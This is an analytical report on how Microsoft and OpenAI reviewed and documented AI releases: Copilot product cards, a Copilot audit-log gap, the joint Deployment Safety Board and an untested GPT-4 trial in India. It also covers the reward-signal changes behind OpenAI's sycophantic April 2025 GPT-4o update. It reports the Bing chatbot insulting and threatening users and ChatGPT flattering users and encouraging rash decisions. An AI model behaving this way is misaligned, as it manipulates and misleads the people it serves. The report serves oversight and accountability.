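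The team chose sources using principles that the National Academy of Medicine, a US advisory body, had published for identifying credible health information on social media. Microsoft's own clinical team does the checking, BenefitsPRO (2026) reported, though the Academy's name gives the product some authority. Copilot Health also shows answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. Good sources make a badly wrong answer less likely, but the model can still misread a source or apply it to someone whose case is different.

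With the user's consent, Copilot Health asks follow-up questions to fill in missing context, such as how long a symptom has lasted and how severe it is. The most useful measure would be how often it asks for a fact that changes the advice. Testers could withhold one such fact from each of several hundred cases and count how often Copilot Health asked for it before answering. The team may have done something like this, but Microsoft doesn't report it.

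Clinical and safety experts helped design large-scale automated tests, and the team red-teamed unusual cases. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, assessed the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. This is the most impressive number in the three cases, but Microsoft doesn't say how many answers each clinician reviewed, how many answers they judged unsafe, how often they disagreed, or how many of them practise in the United States, the only country where the product is available. Microsoft's *Copilot Health* (2026) describes what is apparently the same group more loosely, as an external panel of physicians who contribute guidance and feedback.

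According to the case study, Microsoft released Copilot Health in May 2026 to "select US users aged 18 and older", the same demographic as in its earlier user research. But SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health to help consumers understand their medical data* (2026) reported that US adults could join a waiting list from 12 March. By 29 May, when Microsoft opened the preview to US adults with a personal, family or premium Microsoft 365 subscription, thousands of people had helped to build and test features such as linking their health records. Many people therefore seem to have used some version of the product before the case study's release date. It isn't clear whether the clinicians had finished their assessments by then.

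Microsoft AI's *Introducing Copilot Health* warns that the product is not intended to diagnose or treat disease. Many people will probably use it for something close to diagnosis anyway. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* reports that an analysis of half a million Copilot conversations showed people relying on AI to interpret symptoms and explain test results. A release review should cover those uses despite the warning. The follow-up questions suggest the team did consider them.

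### What an outsider could check

Most of the figures in the cases measure how much work Microsoft did or how much material it prepared, and none of them is a test result.

| Product | Reported with numbers or dates | Only characterised | Needed to check the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 | Over 2,000 MAI-Image-2 images reviewed by hand | "Strong" filters; "very small number" of potentially harmful images; low risk | Harmful images per 1,000 prompts, with and without filters; share of harmless images blocked |
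| Copilot Cowork | Preview in March, general release in June | "Higher degree of resistance" to attacks | Success rate for each type of attack; what Microsoft compared it with; how often actions skip approval |
| Copilot Health | Over 250 clinicians; answer cards for over 500 conditions and treatments | "Large-scale" automated testing; credible sources | Rate of unsafe answers, by severity; how often it fails to ask a vital question |

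Failure rates would help most, but outsiders would also need any acceptance thresholds the teams set in advance. If a team decides what is good enough after seeing the results, almost anything can pass. Microsoft's 2022 Standard told teams to set release criteria for many of its goals, so some thresholds probably exist. The image team might have required, for example, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 hostile prompts produce a harmful picture, and then measured 1 in 2,500. Publishing both figures would let readers judge the target as well as the result.

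Customers would also need some explanation of the tests. Cowork's evaluations relied partly on language models to judge its output, and Microsoft says its own researchers have found significant validity gaps in that method. Customers would also need to know which model version the testers used, because the models in the product change. The application card lists Claude Opus 4.7, while Cowork launched in June with Opus 4.8.

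Microsoft reports no disagreement in any of the three cases. Someone may have argued for delaying Cowork until Data Loss Prevention was ready, or for requiring approval of every message, including those to the user. If so, readers can't find out why that person was overruled or who decided. Microsoft doesn't name anyone who accepted the residual risk or say what would have led the reviewers to refuse a release.

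The cases also leave out the options the teams rejected. The image team could have blocked all pictures of children, and the health team could have declined every question about symptoms. Either choice would have prevented some harm but made the product much less useful. A few sentences on why the teams rejected such options would show how Microsoft weighs safety against usefulness.

Keeping some details private is reasonable, because a full list of failures could help attackers, and competitors might quote the figures without publishing their own. These concerns are weaker for overall failure rates, and independent assessors could examine the rest in confidence. Microsoft could ask the ten outside firms it worked with over the past year, which have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. It also has agreements with government testing institutes in the US and the UK that could do this.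 It doesn't say whether any of them tested these products.

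## What customers were told about Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. A company that buys it never sees the impact assessment, the red team's findings or the reviewers' comments, so it has to rely mostly on what Microsoft publishes to decide what its staff may use the product for. Microsoft explained the product in a document called a transparency note until 17 February 2026, when it retired the note and moved its contents into an application card. Microsoft's equivalent documents for services on which customers build their own AI are called platform cards.

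### The application card

When a user types a request, Copilot adds relevant material from the files, emails and chats that the user already has permission to open. It sends the longer prompt to a language model, runs the answer through filters and shows it to the user. Microsoft calls adding this material "grounding" and considers it an important protection against invented answers.

Microsoft gives five examples of intended uses: chatting, searching company documents, summarising, writing and transcribing. Suppose a town council wants Copilot to summarise each application for a hardship grant and suggest which are urgent. Summarising is an intended use, but Microsoft tells customers to avoid uses that could have a "consequential impact on life opportunities or legal status", such as those affecting people's legal rights or their access to employment, housing or welfare benefits. It also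 warns that uses that "diagnose patients or prescribe medications" could cause significant harm.

Further down the card, Microsoft's advice is softer. It says customers who use Copilot for consequential decisions should be cautious and make sure the people affected can understand the decision, appeal against it and correct their data. The council could therefore conclude either that it should drop the idea or that it may go ahead with an appeals process. A personnel department that wants help sorting job applications would be just as unsure. Microsoft may have left this open on purpose, since hospitals and banks have plenty of harmless uses for Copilot.

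These warnings closely follow two of the three triggers for Microsoft's Sensitive Use review, injury and life opportunities. The card does not list the third, human rights, among its limitations. Microsoft's own teams must go through extra review when a trigger applies, while customers receive only advice. The warnings also come at the end of a list that begins with compatibility problems, the need for an internet connection and the time needed to learn the product, so a hurried reader could easily miss them.

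Microsoft's definition of performance is the weakest part of the card: "We broadly consider performance to mean that the application performs as users expect." Microsoft's reason is that two people can disagree about how useful the same answer is. That's fair for a draft email, but much less convincing for a summary of a grant application, because the summary either mentions the applicant's eviction notice or leaves it out. The definition also makes performance depend on users' expectations, which Microsoft's own marketing influences.

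Microsoft measures the quality of Copilot's answers by testing whether the sources support them, whether they are relevant and whether the citations fit. The test sets include factual questions, summaries and tasks that draw on several documents, and Microsoft uses language models to grade many of the results. The safety tests cover nine risks, including hateful content, self-harm, insecure code and prompt injection. Microsoft ran all these tests with its safeguards switched on, so the results should reflect the product that customers get.

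The card contains no scores from any of the tests. It describes only text prompts in the safety tests, although Microsoft tested quality with both text and images. Customers therefore can't tell whether anyone checked for harmful instructions hidden in an image.

The council would most like to know what percentage of summaries leave out or invent something important. Microsoft probably has a figure close to that. Without it, the council would have to run its own trial, perhaps by comparing Copilot's summaries of 200 old applications with the originals. Other customers with similar worries would have to do much the same.

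Microsoft is more open about the safeguards. It describes the filters, the standing instructions it gives the model, the links to source documents and the reminders that users are dealing with AI. It also admits that Copilot may add information to a summary that isn't in the sources. The links help an officer check a sentence Copilot wrote, but they don't show which facts it left out.

Microsoft leaves the remaining precautions to the customer. Staff should review Copilot's answers and avoid relying on them too much, and the organisation should work out which laws apply to its use. Microsoft recommends letting Copilot search the web, but notes that its search engine, Bing, handles those queries under different data rules. The advice meant only for deployers is surprisingly limited. It lists three reports, on usage, adoption and business value, none of which counts wrong answers. The closest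 substitute for such a count is users' thumbs-down feedback, which administrators can read.

### "For entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft gave users of the consumer version of Copilot a much blunter warning. In terms that took effect on 24 October, Microsoft (2025) told them that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and that they shouldn't rely on it for important advice. The terms covered the standalone Copilot apps, the Copilot website and conversations with Copilot inside other Microsoft apps. They excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot unless an app or service stated otherwise, so the council would have had no reason to think the warning applied to its product.

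The same terms also covered shopping through Copilot and letting it carry out tasks. They made users solely responsible for any action they asked Copilot to take, and required them to cover Microsoft's costs if their use led to a legal claim. In March 2026, while these terms were in force, Microsoft opened the waiting list for Copilot Health, which helps people understand their medical records, a use that is hard to see as entertainment.

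Social media users noticed the line in spring 2026. In April, ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reported Microsoft's explanation that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing. A spokesperson said the company would change it in the next update.

The history only partly supports this explanation. According to ITPro, versions of the terms going back to 2023 described the services as "for entertainment purposes", without the word "only". Microsoft rewrote the terms in October 2025, saying it had made them clearer and simpler, and the new version of the line was stronger. Microsoft had therefore revised the sentence about six months before calling it out of date. It most likely kept the line because lawyers wanted to limit the company's liability. Its rivals use less sweeping language for the same purpose.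 OpenAI and xAI ask users not to treat answers as their only source of truth, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be inaccurate.

Microsoft has since changed its Services Agreement, the broader contract for its consumer products, effective 30 September. The update renamed the agreement's Copilot section and clarified which versions of Copilot it covers (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's summary of the changes doesn't mention the entertainment line, which was in the separate Copilot terms.

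Microsoft already treats Copilot as a serious tool in its guidance for consumers. Its transparency note dated 18 August (Microsoft, 2026) lists research, shopping, studying, file analysis and sending email through Copilot Cowork among the intended uses. The note encourages users to double-check facts before they act on an answer, and repeats the business card's definition of performance word for word.

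In some ways the consumer note is more useful than the business card. For example, it explains that Copilot might translate "she is a doctor" into Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, and then back into English as "he is a doctor". It also warns plainly that hidden instructions can deceive agents. But it has no equivalent of the business card's warnings about employment, credit and housing, even though a private landlord might well use a personal account to compare tenants.

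The two products are also becoming harder for users to tell apart. On 25 September, Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* that Microsoft was combining the consumer and Microsoft 365 Copilot apps into one app with tabs. The August note covers people who sign in with a personal account, and Microsoft refers those with a work or school account to a separate card, "Microsoft Copilot (for organizations)". Someone who uses both accounts on one laptop could therefore get different warnings about what looks like the same product.

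### From the model developer to the customer

Microsoft didn't train most of the models behind Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's card lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own test results in system cards, so a customer who wants to understand Copilot's risks has to read documents from at least three companies.

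Microsoft refers readers to the model developers' documents for details of the training data. For the known limitations of OpenAI's models, it refers them to its own transparency note for Azure OpenAI, the cloud service that supplies those models. For the known limitations of Anthropic's models, it cites only the system card for Sonnet 4.5, although Copilot also uses Opus 4.5.

The application card doesn't show which model handles which task. Microsoft says only that it matches each feature to a suitable model. If one developer reported that its model invented facts in 2% of summaries and another reported 5%, the council couldn't tell which figure was relevant to its grant applications. Neither figure would exactly match Copilot's error rate, because Copilot adds Microsoft's instructions and filters as well as the council's own files. Only Microsoft can test that combination for all its customers,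 but its card is the only one that doesn't include test results.

The customer may then have to write its own assessment. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment*, from June 2025, is a template that helps public bodies do this for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The customer rates the likelihood and severity of each harm, then records how it will respond. It makes sense for the customer to do this, since Microsoft can't know how each public body will use the product, but the customer has to estimate the likelihood of errors without knowing how often Copilot makes them.

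The template also contains sample answers written in the customer's voice. One states, based on documents from Microsoft and the model developers, that developers trained the models with "privacy by design", which included filtering out personal data where possible. If the council keeps this answer and signs the form, its own assessment will include a developer's general assurance that nobody in the process has quantified or checked.

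Microsoft's next sample answer is that there are "no other less intrusive means", in response to a question about whether the customer could achieve the same result with less personal data. This is a remarkable answer for a supplier to draft about its own product, because the question is supposed to make the customer consider alternatives. In a third sample answer, Microsoft uses the name "Copilot" as evidence that users will understand the product's limits. Microsoft tells customers to adapt the examples and make their own judgements, and says the template isn't legal advice, but a busy official may well leave much of the text unchanged.

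Unlike Microsoft's own published impact assessment form, the template has a line for the name of whoever approves the residual risks. If the organisation overrules its data protection officer, it must record who did so and why.

The template also makes customers solely responsible for using the latest documentation. It cites the transparency note that Microsoft retired eight months later.

### The missing audit records

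The template lists poor record-keeping as a risk. Microsoft explains that without enough logging, a public body might not notice fraudulent access to citizens' records. It suggests using its own audit log, which records what users do. In separate auditing guidance, Microsoft tells customers that the system logs Copilot activity automatically once auditing is on.

This wasn't always true. On 4 July 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman noticed that Copilot sometimes opened a file and used its contents without the log showing it. Korman describes the discovery in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Further tests showed that users could also cause the gap deliberately. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the fault affected files in SharePoint Online, where many organisations keep their shared documents.

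If the council suspected a grants officer of reading a neighbour's application, an investigator might search the log, find no entry for the file and close the case. Before the fix, the missing entry would have been very weak evidence, because the officer could have read the application through Copilot without leaving an entry.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Three days earlier, the company had told Korman that it didn't plan to inform customers or give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public reference for a security vulnerability, heise online's *AI assistant* reported. Customers could find out from Korman's article of 19 August or from later press coverage. The problem was probably much older than Korman's discovery. heise online noted that at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, AI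 start-up founder Michael Bargury had pointed out errors in the logging of AI file access.

Microsoft searched a separate set of logs and found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to harm customers. This is reassuring about attacks, but customers can't repeat the search, and it doesn't make their old audit logs complete. Korman first came across the gap by accident, so ordinary use had presumably left gaps too. An organisation that had relied on the logs for a disciplinary case or a legal request needed to know which months were unreliable.

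Microsoft may have thought a notice was unnecessary because customers had nothing to install, which would be a reasonable argument for many software flaws but is a poor one for a flaw in records that customers use as evidence. The other promises in the documents wouldn't necessarily have helped. Microsoft commits to notifying customers within 72 hours of declaring a personal data breach, but it might not count a missing log entry as a breach. The template recommends reviewing an assessment after changes such as new features, regions or internal policies, but its examples don't include discovering that a safeguard hasn't been working.

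A new customer wouldn't learn about the fault from the application card either. Microsoft moved its guidance into the card six months after the fix and didn't include a section on past incidents.

### What customers ask for

Like Copilot's customers, many other companies struggle to get information from their AI suppliers. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, examines how companies carry out AI impact assessments. The Forum consulted more than 60 companies through a workshop, other meetings and interviews, and many had trouble getting the information they needed from model developers and system providers.

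This is useful evidence of a common problem, but it isn't a survey and can't show how common the problem is. The companies spoke anonymously, and Berrick writes of "many" or "some" rather than giving numbers. The group was mostly Forum members and included AI developers as well as deployers. Companies that take part in discussions about AI governance may ask harder questions than most.

The report is still helpful because it lists what these companies want to know. The table compares some of their questions with the contents of Microsoft's card.

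| What companies told Berrick they ask | What the Microsoft 365 Copilot card offers |
|---|---|
| What data did the developer use to train the model, and is any of it sensitive? | A referral to the model developers' documents |
| What is the system for? | Five examples of intended uses |
| What limits are there on its use? | Warnings about injury, life opportunities and high-stakes fields, along with practical limitations |
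| Did anyone test for bias, and what were the results? | A mention of tests for "hate and unfairness", without results |
| Which measures did the supplier use for accuracy? | The names of the measures, without scores |
| What safeguards are in place? | A fairly full description, without failure rates |

The card covers purpose and safeguards well but is poor wherever a customer needs a number. Berrick found several reasons why suppliers don't answer questions. Training datasets can be too large for anyone to describe properly, and some suppliers want to protect commercial secrets. The sales staff and lawyers who deal with customers often lack the technical knowledge, and a model developer may never have given the information to the company selling the finished system.

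The last of these could explain why Microsoft says so little about training data, since OpenAI and Anthropic may not have shared much with it. But Microsoft ran the tests itself, so this can't explain why the scores are missing.

Customers don't always ask for more information. Berrick found that organisations may look less closely at well-known suppliers and at those they already work with, and for most offices Microsoft is both. This seems risky, because the audit log fault was in one of the world's most widely used office products.

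Several companies told the Forum that suppliers had begun to share more in recent years, and some were writing cards of their own for customers. They said this in 2024, before Microsoft introduced its application cards, so their comments can't show whether customers find the new format more helpful. The 2024 study that linked model cards to more downloads can't show this either, because people can download a model without understanding its card or using the model more safely because of it.

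Some customers can get more than the public documents. One company told the Forum it had got answers by citing its legal obligations and the damage secrecy could do to the supplier's reputation. A bank said its regulators expected it to question its suppliers. Berrick suggests asking fewer questions, finding someone at the supplier who can answer them and, where appropriate, considering another product. A large bank can probably do all of this, but a small council whose staff already work in Word, Outlook and Teams can't easily threaten to leave and will probably have to rely on the published card.

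## GPT-4 in Bing and the joint safety board

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft had already used another company's model in a product. In February 2023, it added OpenAI's GPT-4 to the chat feature of its search engine, Bing, about five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. Because either company could release the model to the public, they had agreed that a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, would review powerful models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had cleared it.

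### What the board was for

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its processes in 2021, when no law required a safety review before release. They agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as Bing.

Staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including results from red teaming and, where appropriate, outside evaluators. The review also covered the model's capabilities, since developers don't always know these when training ends. After this joint review of the model, GPT-4 also had to pass a separate Microsoft review as part of the finished Bing product.

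Microsoft's description leaves out most of what outsiders would need to judge the board's power. It doesn't name the members, say how many came from each company, give the thresholds or explain what happened when the two companies disagreed. It also calls the process a review, without saying that a release needed the board's approval.

There is some evidence that the safety board withheld approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. It reports that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. It may have rejected the other two or not reached them yet.

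### The test in India

Microsoft had been testing a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India since late 2020, using older models. In November 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude and dismissive.

The public learned in June 2024, from a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, that GPT-4 might have been involved. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval before testing the new Bing in India. He said the board found out from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

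Kokotajlo was repeating to a reporter what someone had told him, and he was not under oath. He had joined OpenAI only that year. He probably took the accusation seriously, since he had been prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. But his informant could have got details wrong, especially about what the board did after it found out.

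Microsoft at first denied the story. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft then changed its account. The later version of the Times article, which The Lowdown Blog (2024) reposted, says Shaw "initially denied" the claims. By then, Microsoft had acknowledged that small tests in India mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later.

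Kokotajlo was therefore right about the central point. In its concession, Microsoft didn't say who decided to start the test, whether anyone at OpenAI had agreed to it, or how many people used the model. Because older models were running in the same chatbot, the concession also doesn't link GPT-4 to any particular complaint, and the user who complained in November may never have spoken to GPT-4.

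Shaw's reference to a predecessor is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 paper, which dates the joint board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models covered. Perhaps the companies began with a looser committee and made it more formal later. If so, some Microsoft staff in 2022 may not have known whose approval they needed, which would excuse them but not the people who designed the process.

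In the Times report, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held defended the company's safety record in general terms but did not address the test. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had run the test without approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The directors were supposed to oversee the whole company but apparently had no independent way of finding out.

### The launch and the long conversations

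Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, accused them of lying or threatened them. On 14 February, during a conversation of about two hours, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

The next day, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February, it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It raised the limits to six and 60 a few days later, and raised them further after that.

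The limit worked because the model receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, each time it answers. If a user has argued with it for an hour, that text is mostly an argument, which makes a hostile reply more likely. Microsoft calls this "conversational drift". Starting a new session removes the old text, so the model goes back to its original instructions. The limit was crude because it also cut off harmless conversations, such as planning a holiday, but Microsoft could apply it at once without retraining the model.

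In its 2023 paper, Microsoft says it red-teamed the model extensively with OpenAI, then ran many more rounds on Bing itself before the preview. It says some testers looked for problems that could arise in ordinary use as well as under deliberate attack. The testing still either missed the problems with long conversations or led to no adequate safeguard against them. The paper lists the session limit among the steps Microsoft took to manage risk, but doesn't mention the conversations that made it necessary.

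Yusuf Mehdi, then in charge of Microsoft's consumer marketing, defended public testing that month. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights later cited the remark in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Mehdi had a point, because paid testers may not have two-hour conversations about their feelings with a search engine, and the preview let Microsoft fix the problem while it still had fairly few users.

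Microsoft had already let the public in India try a Bing chatbot, and at least one person had reported rude behaviour more than two months before the launch. A proper review of the Indian test would have shown such complaints to the people responsible for checking whether the new model might do the same. The review might not have changed the launch date, but it could easily have required a limit on session length.

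### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, people inside OpenAI also disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the safety board's review at all. The model, which OpenAI announced that November, was a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Altman told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, that the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. In a video deposition played in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman was telling the truth when he said this. She answered "no".

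This is sworn evidence from a participant in the conversation, so it is stronger than Kokotajlo's account of India, but it is still one person's account of what another said. Murati now runs a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and had wider complaints about Altman. The Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports her testimony that he was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her and others.

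Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, relied on Murati for his account of this episode, so it does not independently confirm hers. In 2023 he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and the Deployment Safety Board. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his sworn testimony on 1 October 2025 that every screenshot in that section came from Murati and that he never asked Kwon about it.

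Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for the defence, asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint safety board, and he didn't know. At the time, he thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but he later realised he had only heard about it secondhand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His memo therefore shows that OpenAI's directors had received the accusation, but adds almost no evidence that it was true.

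The accounts also differ on whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released it without one. TokenFeed, a site that summarises other outlets' news, reports that Murati checked with Kwon and then made sure the model went through the board. TokenFeed is a weak source, but its version fits Murati's testimony at least as well as Molo's does. If it's correct, Altman's alleged statement was an attempt to avoid a review, which failed because Murati checked what he had said.

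Outsiders can't tell whether the rules required a review of GPT-4 Turbo, because Microsoft and OpenAI never published their thresholds. A cheaper version of a model that the board has already seen may be no more dangerous than the original. But lower prices bring more users, and a model that can read a whole book at once may be able to do things the original couldn't.

### What the trial could settle

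Musk, an early donor to OpenAI who now owns a competitor, sued in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Safety reviews came up because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had put products ahead of that mission and that people could not trust Altman.

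Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified for Musk on 7 May. She did not think the model in the Indian test was a great danger, but she thought the precedent mattered. This seems fair. An early GPT-4 in a search engine could upset or mislead people, but it wasn't going to cause a catastrophe. A review was still important because the companies expected to build much more capable models, and staff who had learned they could start a test first and get approval later might do the same with those.

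Jurors also heard from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports his opinion that a nonprofit's directors could not accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume that these things had happened, so his opinion isn't evidence that Altman did them.

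Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. This matters for release reviews because they seem to have depended on Altman to tell them what the safety board had decided. If he told them that the safety board had approved three enhancements when it had approved only one, they needed another source to find out.

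Microsoft's lawyers mostly tried to distance the company from the dispute. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that they kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described. That may have been a good defense against many of Musk's complaints about OpenAI's management, but it doesn't apply to the Indian test, which Microsoft ran.

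The verdict concerned whether the defendants were liable to Musk over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. It did not decide whether Microsoft had broken an agreement with OpenAI by testing GPT-4 in India, whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, or whether either model was safe to release. Readers still have to judge those questions from the testimony and Microsoft's admission.

### Why Microsoft could go ahead

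The simplest explanation for the test in India is that nothing in Microsoft's own systems prevented it. Search companies constantly test changes by sending a small share of their traffic to a new version. If an engineer wants 1% of users in one country to get answers from a new model, and the release software requires only a manager's approval, the test can start the same day. The engineer may never have heard of a joint safety board, or may think of the test as an experiment and not a release.

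Software could enforce the board's decision by refusing to send users' questions to the model until it found a record of the board's approval. An engineer who wanted to start a test would then have to get the approval or persuade someone to override the control, and the system would record a name and date for any override. Both companies would need this check, because otherwise Microsoft could start a test with the copy of the model it already had, or OpenAI could release the same model through ChatGPT.

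The same control would have made the argument about GPT-4 Turbo less important. Whatever Altman said about the lawyers' opinion, the release would still have waited for a record from the board or a written decision that the model was exempt. Murati would not have needed to call Kwon to find out whether the rules applied.

Even with a technical control, the companies would have to agree on what counts as a new model and on whether a small test with real users is a deployment, and someone would have to be willing to enforce the rules. If Kokotajlo is right, the board knew about the test in India before the wider launch and let Microsoft carry on. It would have been awkward for OpenAI's representatives to punish Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and invested $10 billion in the company in 2023.

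### What became of the board

The joint safety board continued after the Bing launch. According to Lopatto, Toner said in her deposition that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. In October 2023, Microsoft said the two companies were still refining the process and expected it to change.

Microsoft and OpenAI have since published separate rules for frontier models. Neither company's published process requires the other's consent for a release, and it's unclear whether the joint board still meets. Even if it does, it would cover only some of the models Microsoft now sells, since Copilot also uses Anthropic's.

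## OpenAI's ChatGPT update of April 2025 and its later release rules

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. As well as praising users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation OpenAI published within days. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. Unlike Microsoft's case studies, it includes a warning from staff that the company decided not to act on.

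### The change in training

OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

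The April update combined changes to memory, user feedback and the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell candles and asks ChatGPT for its opinion. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if user feedback makes up 30% of the total, the flattering answer leads by 0.69 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, but it believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which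 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that combining them caused ChatGPT's flattery. The company also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory generally did so.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested the combined model in several ways. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered what a malicious user might do and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress over time.

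The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

This was a very poor test for sycophancy, because users who enjoy flattery will click thumbs-up and come back, which raises the score. The same kind of clicks had also helped train the model, so the test partly measured how good the model had become at getting them.

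Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy directly. This is hard to excuse, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had also been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but hadn't made that work part of the release process.

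### Why the launch went ahead

The update did well in OpenAI's tests, but some of the company's experts felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI let good results outweigh its testers' warning, even though those results didn't measure what the testers were worried about. They showed that the model could still do maths and that people enjoyed using it, which would also be true of a model that told everyone what they wanted to hear. The decision wasn't absurd at the time, because testers probably feel uneasy about many models that turn out fine, and a company that stopped whenever someone had a bad feeling would release very little.

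A short delay would have caused little disruption. Staff could have written 200 prompts in which the user was mistaken or about to do something rash, then counted how often the old and new models each agreed with the user. If agreement had risen from 20% to 45%, for example, staff wouldn't have had to rely on impressions. OpenAI doesn't mention any deadline that ruled this out.

In its later explanation, OpenAI also did not name the person who made the decision or say whether any tester asked for a delay. OpenAI had first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, without mentioning the testers.

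### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI watched how people used the new model over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

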